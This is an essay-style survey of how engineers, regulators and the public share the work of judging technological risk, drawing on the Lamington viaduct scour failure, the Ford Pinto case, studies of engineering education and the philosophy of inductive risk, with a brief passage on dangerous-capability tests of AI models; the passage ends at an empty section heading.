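# Shared responsibility for judging technological risk among engineers, regulators and the public

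## What judging a technological risk involves and who takes part

Technological risk is the possibility that something people build or operate, such as a bridge, a reactor or a rocket, will cause harm. Judging such a risk means finding out what could go wrong, estimating how likely and how bad it would be, and deciding whether to go ahead. Engineers do much of this work but rarely all of it. Managers set budgets, regulators set limits, outside reviewers check the calculations, and teachers shape the habits that engineers bring to the job. People who ride trains or live near plants bear most of the consequences. A risk judgement is shared when different people or bodies carry out different parts of the work. Philosophers and engineers disagree about how to divide the work, and especially about who should decide that a risk is small enough.

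### Hazard, risk and the usual stages

A hazard is the possibility of an unwanted event, such as a river washing away the ground under a bridge. Risk adds a measure of how likely the event is and how much harm it would do. Engineers usually multiply the two, according to *Risk and Responsibility* (van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist, 2013). A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 people comes to 0.05 deaths a year, and so does a one-in-twenty yearly chance of an accident that kills one. Many people would not treat those two risks alike. They also care whether they chose the risk, whether they can control it and who benefits, and most writers on the ethics of risk now accept that these factors affect whether a risk is acceptable. Sometimes the multiplication is impossible because nobody can put a probability on the outcomes or even list them.

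The usual stages of the work appear in ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the standard better known as ISO 31000. (ISO is the international federation of national standards bodies.) Its names for some of the stages are cumbersome, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, use shorter ones:

1. Planning: settle what system is under judgement, and fix the criteria for how much risk is tolerable.
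2. Identification: find the sources of risk and the events that could follow from them.
3. Analysis: estimate likelihood and consequences.
4. Evaluation: compare the estimate with the criteria and decide whether to act.
5. Mitigation: reduce the risk until what remains is acceptable.

In practice people go through these stages more than once. The process starts with a choice about values, because people set the criteria before they measure anything, and ISO recommends that the criteria reflect the organisation's values and the views of those affected.

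ISO uses "risk assessment" to cover identification, analysis and evaluation. Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist end assessment before evaluation, which is more convenient for describing who does what. In their usage, risk assessment means finding what could go wrong and estimating how likely and how bad it would be. Risk acceptance is the decision that an assessed risk is low enough, or worthwhile enough, to take.

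### A railway bridge over the Clyde

In *The Social Nature of Engineering and Its Implications for Risk Taking*, Ross and Athanassoulis describe an engineer making a routine decision about how much stress a railway bridge in a busy city should withstand. A bridge that is too weak endangers passengers and neighbours, but making it too strong wastes money, and nobody knows whether the worst stresses will ever come.

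Lamington viaduct, which carries the main line between London and Glasgow over the River Clyde, is a real bridge that went through every stage of their imaginary example. On 31 December 2015 a passenger train crossed it at about 110 mph while one of its piers was giving way because of scour, the digging-out of a river bed by fast water around a pier. Nobody was hurt, but the line stayed shut for more than seven weeks. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Structural failure caused by scour at Lamington viaduct, South Lanarkshire* (2016) reconstructs the history.

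Planning, for scour, means picking a flood to design against. British railway schemes use the 200-year flood, which has a 1 in 200 chance of being exceeded in any year. At Lamington that is a flow of 430 cubic metres a second. Hydrologists can estimate the 430, but nothing in hydrology picks out the 200. A formula in RSSB's *Impact of scour and flood risk on railway structures*, a study from 2004 for Britain's rail safety board, makes plain what the choice buys. If a flood has a 1 in N chance each year and the bridge is to stand for L years, the chance of meeting at least one flood that size is

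P = 1 − (1 − 1/N)^L

The term in brackets is the chance of escaping the flood in one year, and raising it to the power L gives the chance of escaping it every year. A bridge meant to last a century has a 63 per cent chance of meeting its 100-year flood, a 39 per cent chance of meeting the 200-year flood, and a chance of just under 10 per cent of meeting the 1,000-year flood. The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but someone still has to decide which of those figures is good enough and pay for it. The researchers wavered, proposing 200 years in one place and 250 in another "for simplicity". They thought 1,000 might suit high-speed lines where no adequate warning is possible.

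Identifying the risk at Lamington required drilling. Old borehole records suggested that the central pier stood on rock. Drilling in 1990 found gravel instead, and further drilling for an assessment in 2005 showed that the foundation reached only 0.375 metres below the river bed.

Consultants scored the bridge using a method that accounts for the river's slope and width, the material of its bed, the angle at which water strikes the piers and the depth of the foundations. A score of 10 means low risk, and anything above 16 makes a bridge "high priority". The central pier scored 16.95, and a more detailed study in 2013 gave 16.66. Such a small drop was unusual, because the first method tends to overestimate risk and a closer study normally lowers the score further. The 2013 study also found that even a flood with a 1 in 2 chance of occurring in any year would make water flow past the pier fast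 enough to risk eroding the bed.

Evaluation then means comparing Lamington's score of 16.95 with the threshold of 16, but that threshold was itself a first estimate, made in the 1980s from a small number of assessments. Some in the industry thought it too strict because so few of the bridges above it had failed. The RSSB researchers found it too lenient. A threshold of 16 matched only a 30-year flood, which a bridge has about a 97 per cent chance of meeting in a century, and protection against the 200-year flood required a threshold of 15.1. Lamington exceeded both thresholds, but for a bridge scoring 15.5, the railway had in effect accepted a level of risk that perhaps nobody had consciously chosen.

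Mitigation cost money, and several bodies decided how much to spend and where. The Office of Rail and Road, the regulator, fixed the total that Network Rail, the owner of the track, could spend. Network Rail's Scottish division then decided which structures to repair, and from 2005 to 2012 it put other work ahead of scour protection at Lamington. In 2012 a government stimulus package paid for 132 scour schemes in England and Wales but did not cover Scotland. Designers had a scheme for Lamington ready in August 2014. Staff considered cheaper versions, approved the full one, and then postponed it from the summer of 2015 to the following year because nobody had sought the environmental permission in time. The engineers responsible for structures formally evaluated the delay and judged it acceptable.

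In the meantime, the railway was supposed to watch the river and close the line in a flood. That procedure had fallen out of use, and most control room staff did not know it existed. More than 100 other vulnerable structures in Scotland also had no effective protection of this kind. When a driver reported a dip in the track on the viaduct that morning, track staff looked for a fault in the rails, found nothing significant and let trains return to full speed. The damaging flood was roughly a 1-in-50-year event, much smaller than the new scheme was meant to withstand. The bridge had survived similar floods in 2009 and 2013 with no apparent harm, but that was poor evidence that it was safe.

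Measurement could establish how deep the foundation went and, within limits, how much water a given flood would bring, but someone had to judge whether to plan for a 200-year flood or a 1,000-year one, and whether Lamington should come before some other bridge. Those choices were not arbitrary, since anyone who knew about the 0.375 metres had a strong reason to spend the money sooner.

### Each engineer's duty, or a task with several owners

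On one view, every engineer is personally responsible for public safety. The 2007 version of the US National Society of Professional Engineers' code required engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". The philosopher Michael Davis treats such a code as an implicit contract, which an engineer enters by joining the profession. Others think the codes merely express duties that come from general ethics. On both accounts, the engineer has a role obligation, a moral duty that comes with the position. In *Risk*, the Engineering Council similarly advises British engineers to challenge assumptions, seek improvements beyond what the law demands and avoid "hiding behind regulations".

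In *Risk and Responsibility*, published in STRUCTURE magazine, structural engineer Jon Schmidt argues emphatically that engineers' duty extends to deciding how much risk is acceptable. Engineers help write the codes that set the permitted level of risk, and because no code covers every case, each engineer must still use judgement on individual designs. This position is appealing because it means a particular person is always obliged to speak up, whatever the budget.

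The other view treats judging risk as a social task shared by several groups. Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist argue that "safe" has to mean that the remaining risk is acceptable, because removing all risk is usually impossible and, where possible, too expensive. What is acceptable depends on what is feasible and reasonable. An engineer told to hold safety paramount therefore still does not know who sets the acceptable level of risk. Traditionally, scientists assess risks, governments and company managers make decisions about them, and engineers reduce them.

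Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist argue that engineers working on a well-established technology can rely on safety standards that the public recognises as legitimate. For a radically new technology no such standards exist, so engineers and scientists must take some part in judging what risk is acceptable, though never as the only party. Ross and Athanassoulis also reject leaving this judgement to individual engineers in isolation, but they assign it chiefly to the profession.

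Hardly anyone holds either view in pure form. The Engineering Council also tells engineers to consult the public and make sure that oversight is independent, and Schmidt approves of writing codes by consensus because it gives non-engineers a say. The remaining disagreement is about what an engineer owes when the shared procedure gives no answer, or one she thinks is wrong. At Lamington, people who stress personal duty will ask whether the engineers who accepted the delay should have refused, while those who stress shared ownership will ask how the budget, the environmental permission and the flood watch came to be the responsibility of different parties.

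### Who decides, who is exposed and who answers

Ross and Athanassoulis distinguish three positions a person can hold towards a risk. The decision maker weighs the alternatives and chooses, the harm bearer suffers if things go badly, and the potential beneficiary gains if they go well. A gambler staking her own money is all three, so she has no complaint against anyone else if she loses. The arrangement is most troubling when the decision maker also stands to gain while somebody else bears the harm.

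Engineering usually falls in between. The people at risk are many and unknown to the engineer, and they are usually a portion of those who benefit. Everybody on the grid benefits from the electricity, but only those living beside the power line are in danger if it comes down. Passengers on the Glasgow line benefited from a fast service and bore the risk from the failing pier, but they had no part in choosing the threshold of 16 or postponing the repairs.

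Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist distinguish nine senses of responsibility. The most important distinction is between forward-looking responsibility, which is a duty to see to it that something is done or prevented, and backward-looking responsibility, which is being open to blame, liability or a demand for explanation after something has happened.

People can be responsible for preventing harm even if they did not cause it. In 1997 the Swedish government adopted a road safety policy, Vision Zero, with the ultimate goal that nobody should be killed or seriously injured in traffic. Drivers remained responsible for how they drove, but the policy made those who design the system, including road managers and the car industry, ultimately responsible for safety. They have this duty because they have the power to improve the roads, and it applies without proof that they caused a particular crash.

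Blame is hard to establish. Philosophers commonly ask whether the person was capable of acting responsibly, helped to cause the outcome, did something wrong, acted freely, and knew or could have known what might follow. Someone who has assessed a risk usually meets the knowledge condition, but whether they did wrong is less certain, since some risks are worth taking. Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist count both recklessness and negligence as wrongdoing. Recklessness is exposing others to a risk one knows to be unacceptable, and negligence is exposing them to an unacceptable risk one should have known about. When many people each contribute a little to an outcome, it may be hard to hold any of them responsible, which is known as the problem of many hands.

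Lamington involved both kinds of responsibility, handled by separate institutions. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch looked ahead, making three recommendations to Network Rail, and it warns against using its findings to assign blame. The criminal court dealt with past conduct, and Network Rail pleaded guilty to failing to have an effective process for managing scour risk. According to the Office of Rail and Road (2021), the charge noted that the company had itself assessed the viaduct as being at higher risk, and in November 2020 the sheriff fined it £10,000, reduced from £15,000. Since nobody had been injured, the offence was exposing people to the risk.

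### Tests of dangerous capabilities in AI models

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Testers typically give the model tasks that stand in for steps of the harmful project and score how far it gets. Although it is called an evaluation, such a test belongs mostly to the identification and analysis of risk. It measures an ability, but does not establish how likely anyone is to misuse that ability, how well the safeguards would hold or how much risk is too much. Ziosi and colleagues examined the five stages for the most advanced general-purpose models and found unresolved problems in each, along with a lack of stable scientific consensus. They list developers, regulators, standards bodies, researchers and outside evaluators among those who might resolve these problems. The case therefore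 looks much like van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist's radically new technology, for which engineers have no recognised standard to rely on. It also matters who does the judging, because a developer that tests its own model and decides on its release stands to profit from releasing it, while the victims of an attack could be people who never used the model.

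## How professional training shapes what engineers accept

Every decision about how much risk to accept involves someone's values, and people's values differ. Ross and Athanassoulis nevertheless think that engineers can reach fairly uniform decisions, because professional training replaces their personal standards with shared ones. If they are right, a railway that leaves such decisions to its engineers is relying on the profession's standards rather than each engineer's own.

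### When it is wrong to expose someone to a risk

On one account, five things are true of a person who faces a risky choice. She is considering an act, she does not fully control its outcome, and she can roughly estimate the chances. Some possible outcomes are good and others bad, for her or for somebody else, and she wants the good ones enough to give the bad ones less weight. A gambler with a 1 per cent chance of winning meets all five conditions if she thinks the prize justifies the bet. She has taken a risk once she recognises that she meets them and places the bet. Requiring that she can estimate the chances excludes some of the hardest cases in engineering, since the designers of a wholly new kind of machine may have no idea how often it will fail.

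To work out when such an act is blameworthy, Ross and Athanassoulis compare two examples of people who endanger strangers. In the philosopher Bernard Williams's example, a man carefully drives a well-maintained lorry and kills a child who runs into the road. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's, someone plays Russian roulette on a victim who is unaware of it. The driver will feel regret, and should, but Ross and Athanassoulis do not hold him responsible for the death. The roulette player has done wrong even if the gun does not fire. The number of people at risk cannot explain the difference, because a driver endangers far more people than the roulette player does.

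They explain it with four tests: whether the goal is worthy; whether the risk is routine, meaning that people widely agree to live with it; whether the burden falls evenly, or at least on the risk-taker as well as the person exposed; and whether the person exposed is complicit in the risk or to blame for being in its way. Roulette fails all four. Driving does well because people have arranged their homes and jobs around it, and nearly everyone endangered by cars also travels in them. Ross and Athanassoulis make an exception for the lifelong pedestrian, but the child in Williams's example is a harder case, having never driven or agreed to anything. The driver's innocence seems to rest mostly on the first two tests and on his having followed society's rules for managing the risk.

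The two philosophers give no weights for these tests and doubt that any formula could. Probability also matters, because someone who acts when harm is likely expects it and so bears more responsibility. But good odds alone do not justify a risk. Under the theory of rational choice, what is acceptable depends on what the decision maker wants, which may be indefensible.

### From personal standards to professional ones

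Two people can agree about the chance of an accident at a nuclear power station and still disagree about building it, because one dreads the worst case more or is more cautious. Ross and Athanassoulis see no consensus on nuclear power, and therefore no strong grounds for calling it either a routine risk or an extraordinary one. They also expect opinions to change as the alternatives look better or worse. Fossil fuels, for example, looked like the safe choice until people began to worry about global warming. Such judgements reflect the character of the person making them, which is a concern when that person is an engineer designing a bridge that strangers will use.

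They argue that an engineer makes decisions as a member of a profession as well as an individual. In their view, engineering has a purpose, as medicine does. Medicine exists for the good of the patient, so a torturer who uses a doctor's knowledge of anatomy is not practising medicine. Engineering exists for human wellbeing, and its central good is safe and efficient innovation that serves it. Someone who joins the profession takes on the obligations of the role. Following the philosopher Michael Hardimon, they add that a person who identifies with a role treats the fact that "this is what engineers do" as a reason to do it. An engineer therefore has a reason to care about safety that a salesman in the same firm may not have. She still has to balance safety against cost and ambition, and since no code can settle every case in advance, she needs trained judgement.

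If this works, engineers will roughly agree about which risks are acceptable, and outsiders can judge any one of them by the profession's public standards. But it is doubtful that a shared purpose leads to shared verdicts, since two engineers who both care about human wellbeing can disagree about whether to build for a 200-year flood or a 1,000-year one. Some of the evidence for the shared purpose is also rather flattering to engineers, such as a 1957 statement in which the National Society of Professional Engineers described the "highest type of engineer" as proud of the good he does in the world. That statement is better evidence of what the profession hoped for than of how its members decide.

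### What is left for regulators and the public

The idea of a routine risk began with wide social agreement, as when people accept the dangers of driving for its benefits. The category is much larger for engineers. An engineer may regard decisions that put thousands of strangers at some risk as ordinary work, and Ross and Athanassoulis ask what entitles her to do so. They first consider her knowledge, since an aeronautical engineer understands better than the passengers what could go wrong on a flight. They rightly doubt that this is enough, because knowing the size of a risk does not entitle anyone to impose it. So they turn to values, and suggest that education and experience may make engineers better than other people at balancing caution against ambition.

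If training makes engineers better judges of risk, that is a good reason to listen to them, but it does not explain why a risk the public has never accepted should count as routine for them. A surgeon may judge better than her patient whether an operation is worth the danger, but she still needs the patient's consent.

Ross and Athanassoulis offer a partial substitute for consent. The engineer should ask whether any reasonable person could object to being exposed to the risk, and a good objection should probably decide the matter. This person is hypothetical because the engineer cannot know who will be using a bridge decades from now. They also distrust people's actual attitudes, since many people are cavalier about technologies whose dangers they have never looked into. Both points are fair, but the neighbours of a proposed chemical plant are easy enough to find, and under this test the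 engineer decides which of their objections are reasonable.

They think the profession should decide which risks society manages and which it eliminates, and should revise its answer "in the context of how we all understand engineering as a profession". The word "all" seems to include the public, but they describe no hearing, vote or regulator through which the public could take part. They mention governing bodies mainly for writing ethical codes. So an outsider can hold an engineer to the profession's standard without having had a say in it.

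### The Ford Pinto

Ross and Athanassoulis's main example of professional standards giving way is the Ford Pinto, a small car that could catch fire when another vehicle hit it hard from behind. They say Ford compared the $137 million cost of a redesign with $49.5 million in compensation for victims, and left the car unchanged. They also say the company overruled engineers or forced them to act against their better judgement. According to an anonymous colleague, by 1971 one engineer, Lou Tubben, was so worried about fuel tanks that he asked to give a presentation on safer designs. His boss agreed, set a date and invited all the company's engineers and its key production planners, but only Tubben and his boss came. Ross and Athanassoulis see this as an example of a role obligation at work, because Tubben took a personal risk to argue for the safety of strangers.

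The familiar version of the case owes much to Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), which alleged that Ford delayed cheap improvements for eight years because an internal cost-benefit analysis showed they would not pay. The magazine printed the sums from a Ford memorandum separately, as *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977):

Benefit = (180 × $200,000) + (180 × $67,000) + (2,100 × $700) ≈ $49.5 million

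Cost = 12,500,000 × $11 ≈ $137 million

The table gives the benefit as the value of preventing 180 deaths by burning, 180 serious burn injuries and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. The cost is $11 for each of 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks, far more vehicles than the roughly two million Pintos then on the road. According to its heading, the table concerns fuel leakage in the rollover test of a federal safety standard. It does not cover rear-end collisions or mention payments to victims. Ross and Athanassoulis are therefore wrong to describe it as a comparison between redesigning the Pinto and compensating the people it burned.

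The moral objection that Ford treated human lives as one financial quantity among others still applies to the memorandum. The memorandum's conclusion depends heavily on the dollar value it assigns to a life. With the other figures unchanged, the improvement's benefits would have matched its cost if Ford's analysts had valued a life at about $690,000 instead of $200,000. Technical knowledge does not help an engineer choose between those values.

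The legal scholar Gary Schwartz disputed the usual account of the Pinto in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), and *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) sets out his main figures. Each year there were 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire per million Pintos in use, compared with 7.3 for small cars generally and 6.8 for all vehicles. The Pinto's death rate from all kinds of accident was 8.7 per cent below the average for subcompacts in 1975 and 4.7 per cent below it in 1976. These figures make it hard to defend Mother Jones's description of the car as a death trap.

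But the complaint was about rear-end collisions, in which the Pinto looks worse. An analysis by Ford for 1975 to 1980 put its rate of deaths in rear-end fires at 2.74, about 22 per cent higher than the 2.24 for comparable cars. Schwartz warned against relying on this comparison. The other cars included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had no fuel tank at the back, and some of the Pintos were built after Ford had modified the design. These flaws bias the result in opposite directions, so the true difference could be larger or smaller. The Chevrolet Vega also passed rear-impact tests that the Pinto failed. In 1978 Ford agreed to recall Pintos to fit a longer filler pipe, a new fuel-cap seal and a plastic shield for the tank.

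Under the four tests, someone who bought a Pinto accepted the considerable dangers of a small car, which she shared with the owners of other small cars. She could hardly have known about the fuel tank, so she was not complicit in that part of the risk, and Schwartz's averages do not refute her complaint about it.

Schwartz also questions whether weighing lives against costs was itself the offence. Two weeks before the best-known lawsuit over a Pinto fire went to the jury, California's supreme court issued a ruling that, as he read it, encouraged manufacturers to consider such trade-offs. He believed many companies were still reluctant to do so because juries found the practice unconscionable. Ford's engineers could not have learned from the law alone what reasoning the public expected of them.

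In *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, Lee and Ermann (1999) conclude from original documents and interviews that nobody at Ford made a "decision" to market an unsafe car. They see the Pinto as the routine product of separate departments within a larger network of organisations. Ross and Athanassoulis's argument depends on management having overridden engineering judgement at some moment. If Lee and Ermann are right, there may have been no such moment, because engineers and others were doing their normal jobs.

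Denny Gioia worked in Ford's recall office in the early 1970s, reading field reports of possible safety problems. MD+DI's *Inside the Cold Calculus of the Problem-Solving Engineer* describes him and his colleagues as engineers who relied on numbers to decide which of many ambiguous cases to report to management. Gioia later thought he might have made a huge difference to the Pinto case. *New Yorker article* (2015), a mailing-list post by Drew Rae, makes the office's standard look less mathematical. Staff wanted a "traceable cause", which in practice meant a pattern that would persuade executives. Rae sees nothing wrong with basing safety on social agreement, but he objects when people mistake that agreement for a formula.

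Gladwell's *The Engineer's Lament* similarly contrasts the public, who think a car either is or is not faulty, with engineers, who expect imperfections and compromises in every car. An engineer without that attitude would never finish a design, but it can also make a serious fault look ordinary. Fuel tanks alarmed Tubben, while the engineers in the recall office did not at first press management about the Pinto fires. Their shared profession does not explain why they reacted so differently.

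### How engineers learn to judge

Ross and Athanassoulis think an engineer learns to tell reasonable objections from unreasonable ones by watching people who do it well and by making decisions of gradually increasing importance. They do not think anyone can teach this skill explicitly. An engineer starts to develop it during her education and finishes in practice. On this account, part of an educator's job is to find good examples and let students make real choices under supervision. Employers have the same job afterwards, and perhaps a larger share of it. The weakness of apprenticeship is that a beginner also picks up the blind spots of the people she watches.

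In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, the sociologist Erin Cech (2014) examined whether American colleges pass on the concern for the public that professional codes require. She repeatedly surveyed students at four colleges about how much they valued professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, understanding how people use machines, and "social consciousness", which includes improving society and helping people in need. Their concern for public welfare declined significantly during their degrees. It did not return among those who took engineering jobs, according to a summary under the same title from the University of North Carolina at Charlotte.

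In an earlier paper, *Trained to Disengage?*, Cech (2010) followed 245 students who entered MIT, the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, Olin College and Smith College in 2003. Between the first and third years, their average rating for understanding the consequences of technology fell from 4.39 to 3.94 on a five-point scale. The rating for professional and ethical responsibilities fell less, from 4.31 to 4.19. The students still thought both were important. They were rating how much these things matter to "a successful career", so some of the fall may reflect what they had learned about employers rather than a change in what they cared about.

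Cech blames three beliefs that students absorb: that public welfare has nothing to do with "real" engineering, that social skills are worth less than technical ones, and that existing social structures are fair. Glessmer (2025), in *Currently reading Cech (2014) "Culture of disengagement in engineering education?"*, quotes these from the 2014 study. Students' commitments correlated with how much their programmes stressed ethical and social matters. But the earlier paper, at least, measured that emphasis by asking the students, and a student who already cares about ethics may notice more of it in her classes. According to the Charlotte summary, the four colleges differed in emphasis but their students' beliefs differed little, which makes it harder to be confident that changing the curriculum would help. Cech recommends bringing ethics into "purely technical" courses, since a separate lecture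 has to compete with everything else students hear about what counts as engineering.

A later study did not find the decline. Howland, Jesiek and colleagues (2024), in *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students*, surveyed students at four other American universities in 2015, 2017 and 2019. Social consciousness held steady, knowledge of ethics improved modestly, and students consistently put health and safety first among engineering considerations. Only 226 of the original 757 respondents completed all three surveys, and they may have been the more conscientious ones. The two teams also used different questions at different colleges, about a decade apart, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

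The results are compatible on one point relevant to Ross and Athanassoulis. Engineering courses may be quite good at teaching that safety matters but do less to make students curious about the people who will use their machines. The reasonable-objection test requires both a commitment to safety and this curiosity, because an engineer who sincerely puts safety first can still fail to imagine what a particular group would object to.

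### Professional autonomy and outside control

Regulators can make up for gaps in an engineer's judgement, but they may also discourage her from using it. Coeckelbergh (2006), in *Regulation or Responsibility?*, begins with this conflict and concludes that it is not real. One of the two kinds of regulation he distinguishes is the prescriptive rule, which might require a shipbuilder to install a firewall every six metres. Such rules record past experience, and inspectors can easily check compliance. However, they may suit an unusual ship badly, and engineers may come to treat them as paperwork and stop thinking about fire.

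Under goal-setting regulation, the authority sets the objective and the engineer chooses the means. She can put a ship's firewall where she likes if she can show that the ship is safe. Britain's Health and Safety Executive moved towards this approach partly because of the Piper Alpha disaster in 1988, when fire and explosions on an oil platform killed 167 people. Offshore companies now have to prepare a "safety case", a document arguing that they have made the risks as low as reasonably practicable. No company can be sure that the regulator will accept its argument, and shipping companies found it hard to know what would count as a demonstration of safety. Some maritime rules let engineers either follow the prescribed requirements or propose an alternative and justify it.

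Coeckelbergh can reconcile autonomy with regulation because he takes autonomy to mean acting on principles one accepts as one's own, rather than doing as one likes. The right regulation can help an engineer do this. When managers want to cut a safety feature, she can point to a legal requirement, which he calls her "ethical life jacket". He also thinks engineers can learn from regulation what the public expects, provided the regulation grows out of public debate. This gives regulators and the public a role that Ross and Athanassoulis leave undefined. Since nobody knows how many engineers are morally mature, he thinks it reasonable for society to regulate rather than assume that all of them are.

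Coeckelbergh also notes that doctors meet their patients, while engineers mostly meet managers and clients and seldom face the people whom a design injures. This difference weakens the comparison between engineering and medicine that Ross and Athanassoulis rely on. An airbag designer may reason that airbags save lives overall and give little thought to very short drivers, who have to sit close enough for the bag to hurt them. Coeckelbergh's remedy is moral imagination, the ability to notice that a technical problem has a moral side, understand how other people would experience a failure, and come up with new options. He admits that researchers still need to find out what encourages it in practising engineers.

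Michael Davis gives a similar diagnosis but puts more weight on the individual. Coeckelbergh borrows from him the idea of "microscopic" vision, according to which people often do wrong because they look at too small a part of the picture, not because they are weak or wicked. Davis regards a professional code as a kind of contract that binds an engineer however many colleagues worked on the same design. The engineering educator Richard Devon has argued instead for a social ethics of engineering. He wants ethicists to study the arrangements through which people make technical decisions, including who takes part and what they know, as well as the conduct of individuals. Coeckelbergh takes a position between the two, holding that engineers share responsibility with politicians, institutions and others, but that sharing it does not make any one engineer less responsible.

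Tubben's empty meeting is a fair test of all three positions. Davis's view explains why Tubben was right to call it and why his colleagues should have come, but most of them ignored that obligation, and the tank was no safer. Someone who follows Devon would ask why Ford left a warning about fuel tanks to a presentation that production planners were free to skip. That question is probably more useful to a company trying to improve, although it could also give the absent engineers an excuse. A rear-impact standard of the kind Coeckelbergh has in mind would have given Tubben a requirement to cite as well as a conviction, but somebody would still have had to choose the speed of the test collision. The American standard used 30 mph in the late 1970s, and regulators decided in 2000 to raise it to 50.

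## Value choices inside a risk estimate

A regulator who raises the speed of a test collision from 30 mph to 50 is openly deciding how much danger drivers should live with. Several philosophers of science think that assessing a risk also requires value judgements, though these are less obvious. They argue that even a careful, unbiased toxicologist has to make them before she can estimate a chemical's cancer risk, so questions of value can't all be left until the scientists have an answer.

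### Which mistake is worse

The best-known form of the argument comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Rudner argued that scientists make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses, which is a central part of their job. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Most people would want more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever put the question to themselves in that form. Others had already pointed out that scientists choose which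 problems to study and bring their prejudices to work. Rudner thought this proved little, since one can reply that choosing a topic comes before the science starts and that a good scientist keeps her prejudices out of it.

The philosopher Carl Hempel called the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Statisticians face this risk whenever they choose a significance level. If a chemical is harmless, a test at the 5 per cent level will flag it as harmful about one time in twenty. A stricter level produces fewer of these false positives but more false negatives, in which a harmful chemical passes. Douglas (2000) explains in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that, for any given experiment, a researcher can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Testing more animals would reduce both, but a two-year cancer study of just 200 rats cost about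 $3 million in the 1990s. Most researchers use the level customary in their field and so accept a balance between the errors that others chose.

### The error-cost threshold

Decision theory makes the connection between evidence and costs exact. Suppose a regulator must either restrict a product or release it, and the probability that it is dangerous is p. Restricting a safe product is a false alarm and releasing a dangerous one is a miss. Measure the cost of each mistake against what the right decision would have brought, so that a correct decision costs nothing. Then:

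Expected cost of restricting = (1 − p) × C_false alarm

Expected cost of releasing = p × C_miss

The regulator should restrict the product when the first of these is smaller than the second. Adding p × C_false alarm to both sides of that inequality gives C_false alarm < p × (C_false alarm + C_miss), and dividing by the sum in brackets gives the rule:

p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

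The threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a product has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, someone who thinks a miss is 99 times worse will restrict it, because their threshold is 1/100, or 1 per cent. Someone who thinks a miss is only 4 times worse will release it, because their threshold is 1/5, or 20 per cent. If the harm from a false alarm is 1 unit, the first person expects to lose 0.95 units by restricting the product and 4.95 by releasing it, while the second expects to lose 0.95 by restricting it and 0.2 by releasing it. The two can therefore disagree about what to do even if they agree about every scientific fact.

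The rule applies what Jeffrey calls the Bayes criterion in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), which is to choose the act with the greatest expected value. His example is a skater who thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break. She should skate if a soaking would be as bad as an afternoon's skating would be good, but stay on the bank if it would be more than four times as bad.

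The formula needs a probability, which may not exist for a new technology. For such cases, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Both people in the example would then restrict the product however remote the danger, since both think a miss is worse. Jeffrey considers this too pessimistic as a general policy, though he admits that extreme caution is sometimes right and that nobody has worked out when. The formula also adds up losses without regard to who bears them. With an industrial chemical, the manufacturer bears most of the losses from false alarms and the public bears most of those from misses, so people who disagree about the ratio are partly disagreeing about whose losses count.

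### Leaving the decision to someone else

The formula has the probability on one side and the costs on the other, which suggests that scientists could supply p and somebody else could supply the costs. Jeffrey proposed this in reply to Rudner, and he had a good reason. Suppose a doctor wants to give a batch of polio vaccine to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence that the batch contains no live virus might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a scientist who simply accepts or rejects that hypothesis will serve either the doctor or the vet badly. Always using the strictest standard would be wrong for the vet. If the scientist reports a probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each apply a different threshold to it.

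Rudner had already answered the proposal that scientists should only report probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports that the probability is p accepts the hypothesis that it is p, and so still has to decide whether she has enough evidence. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection among the strongest against his view and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it. He also admitted that science as people know it looks nothing like what he proposed. Textbooks, for example, present Maxwell's equations as laws, with no probability attached.

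How much Rudner's answer matters depends on the case. Suppose the 5 per cent estimate is shaky and the true figure could be anywhere from 0.5 to 15 per cent. The person with the 20 per cent threshold would release the product anyway. For the person with the 1 per cent threshold, the decision depends on whether the scientist did enough work to rule out a figure below 1 per cent.

People's limited ability to reason creates a further difficulty for Jeffrey. Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher writing in *Research in Ethics and Engineering*, a journal issue edited by Brumsen and Roeser (2004), observes that nobody can keep track of a probability for every belief. An engineer redesigning one part of a machine temporarily takes the other parts for granted. Hansson imagines checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. He would say that he knows it is unloaded, but he would stop saying so if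 somebody pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger.

Science applies one general standard of proof, under which anyone who claims a new effect has to establish it, whatever the practical consequences. Hansson thinks this is sensible for a textbook but indefensible as the only basis for decisions about a suspected poison. He would let policy makers act on weaker evidence, still under scientific guidance. But a toxicologist who lowers the standard for her own results still relies on biochemistry that others accepted under the ordinary standard, and no one could rework all of it. Any probability she reports therefore depends on many earlier decisions about what to treat as settled.

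### The same rats, read three times

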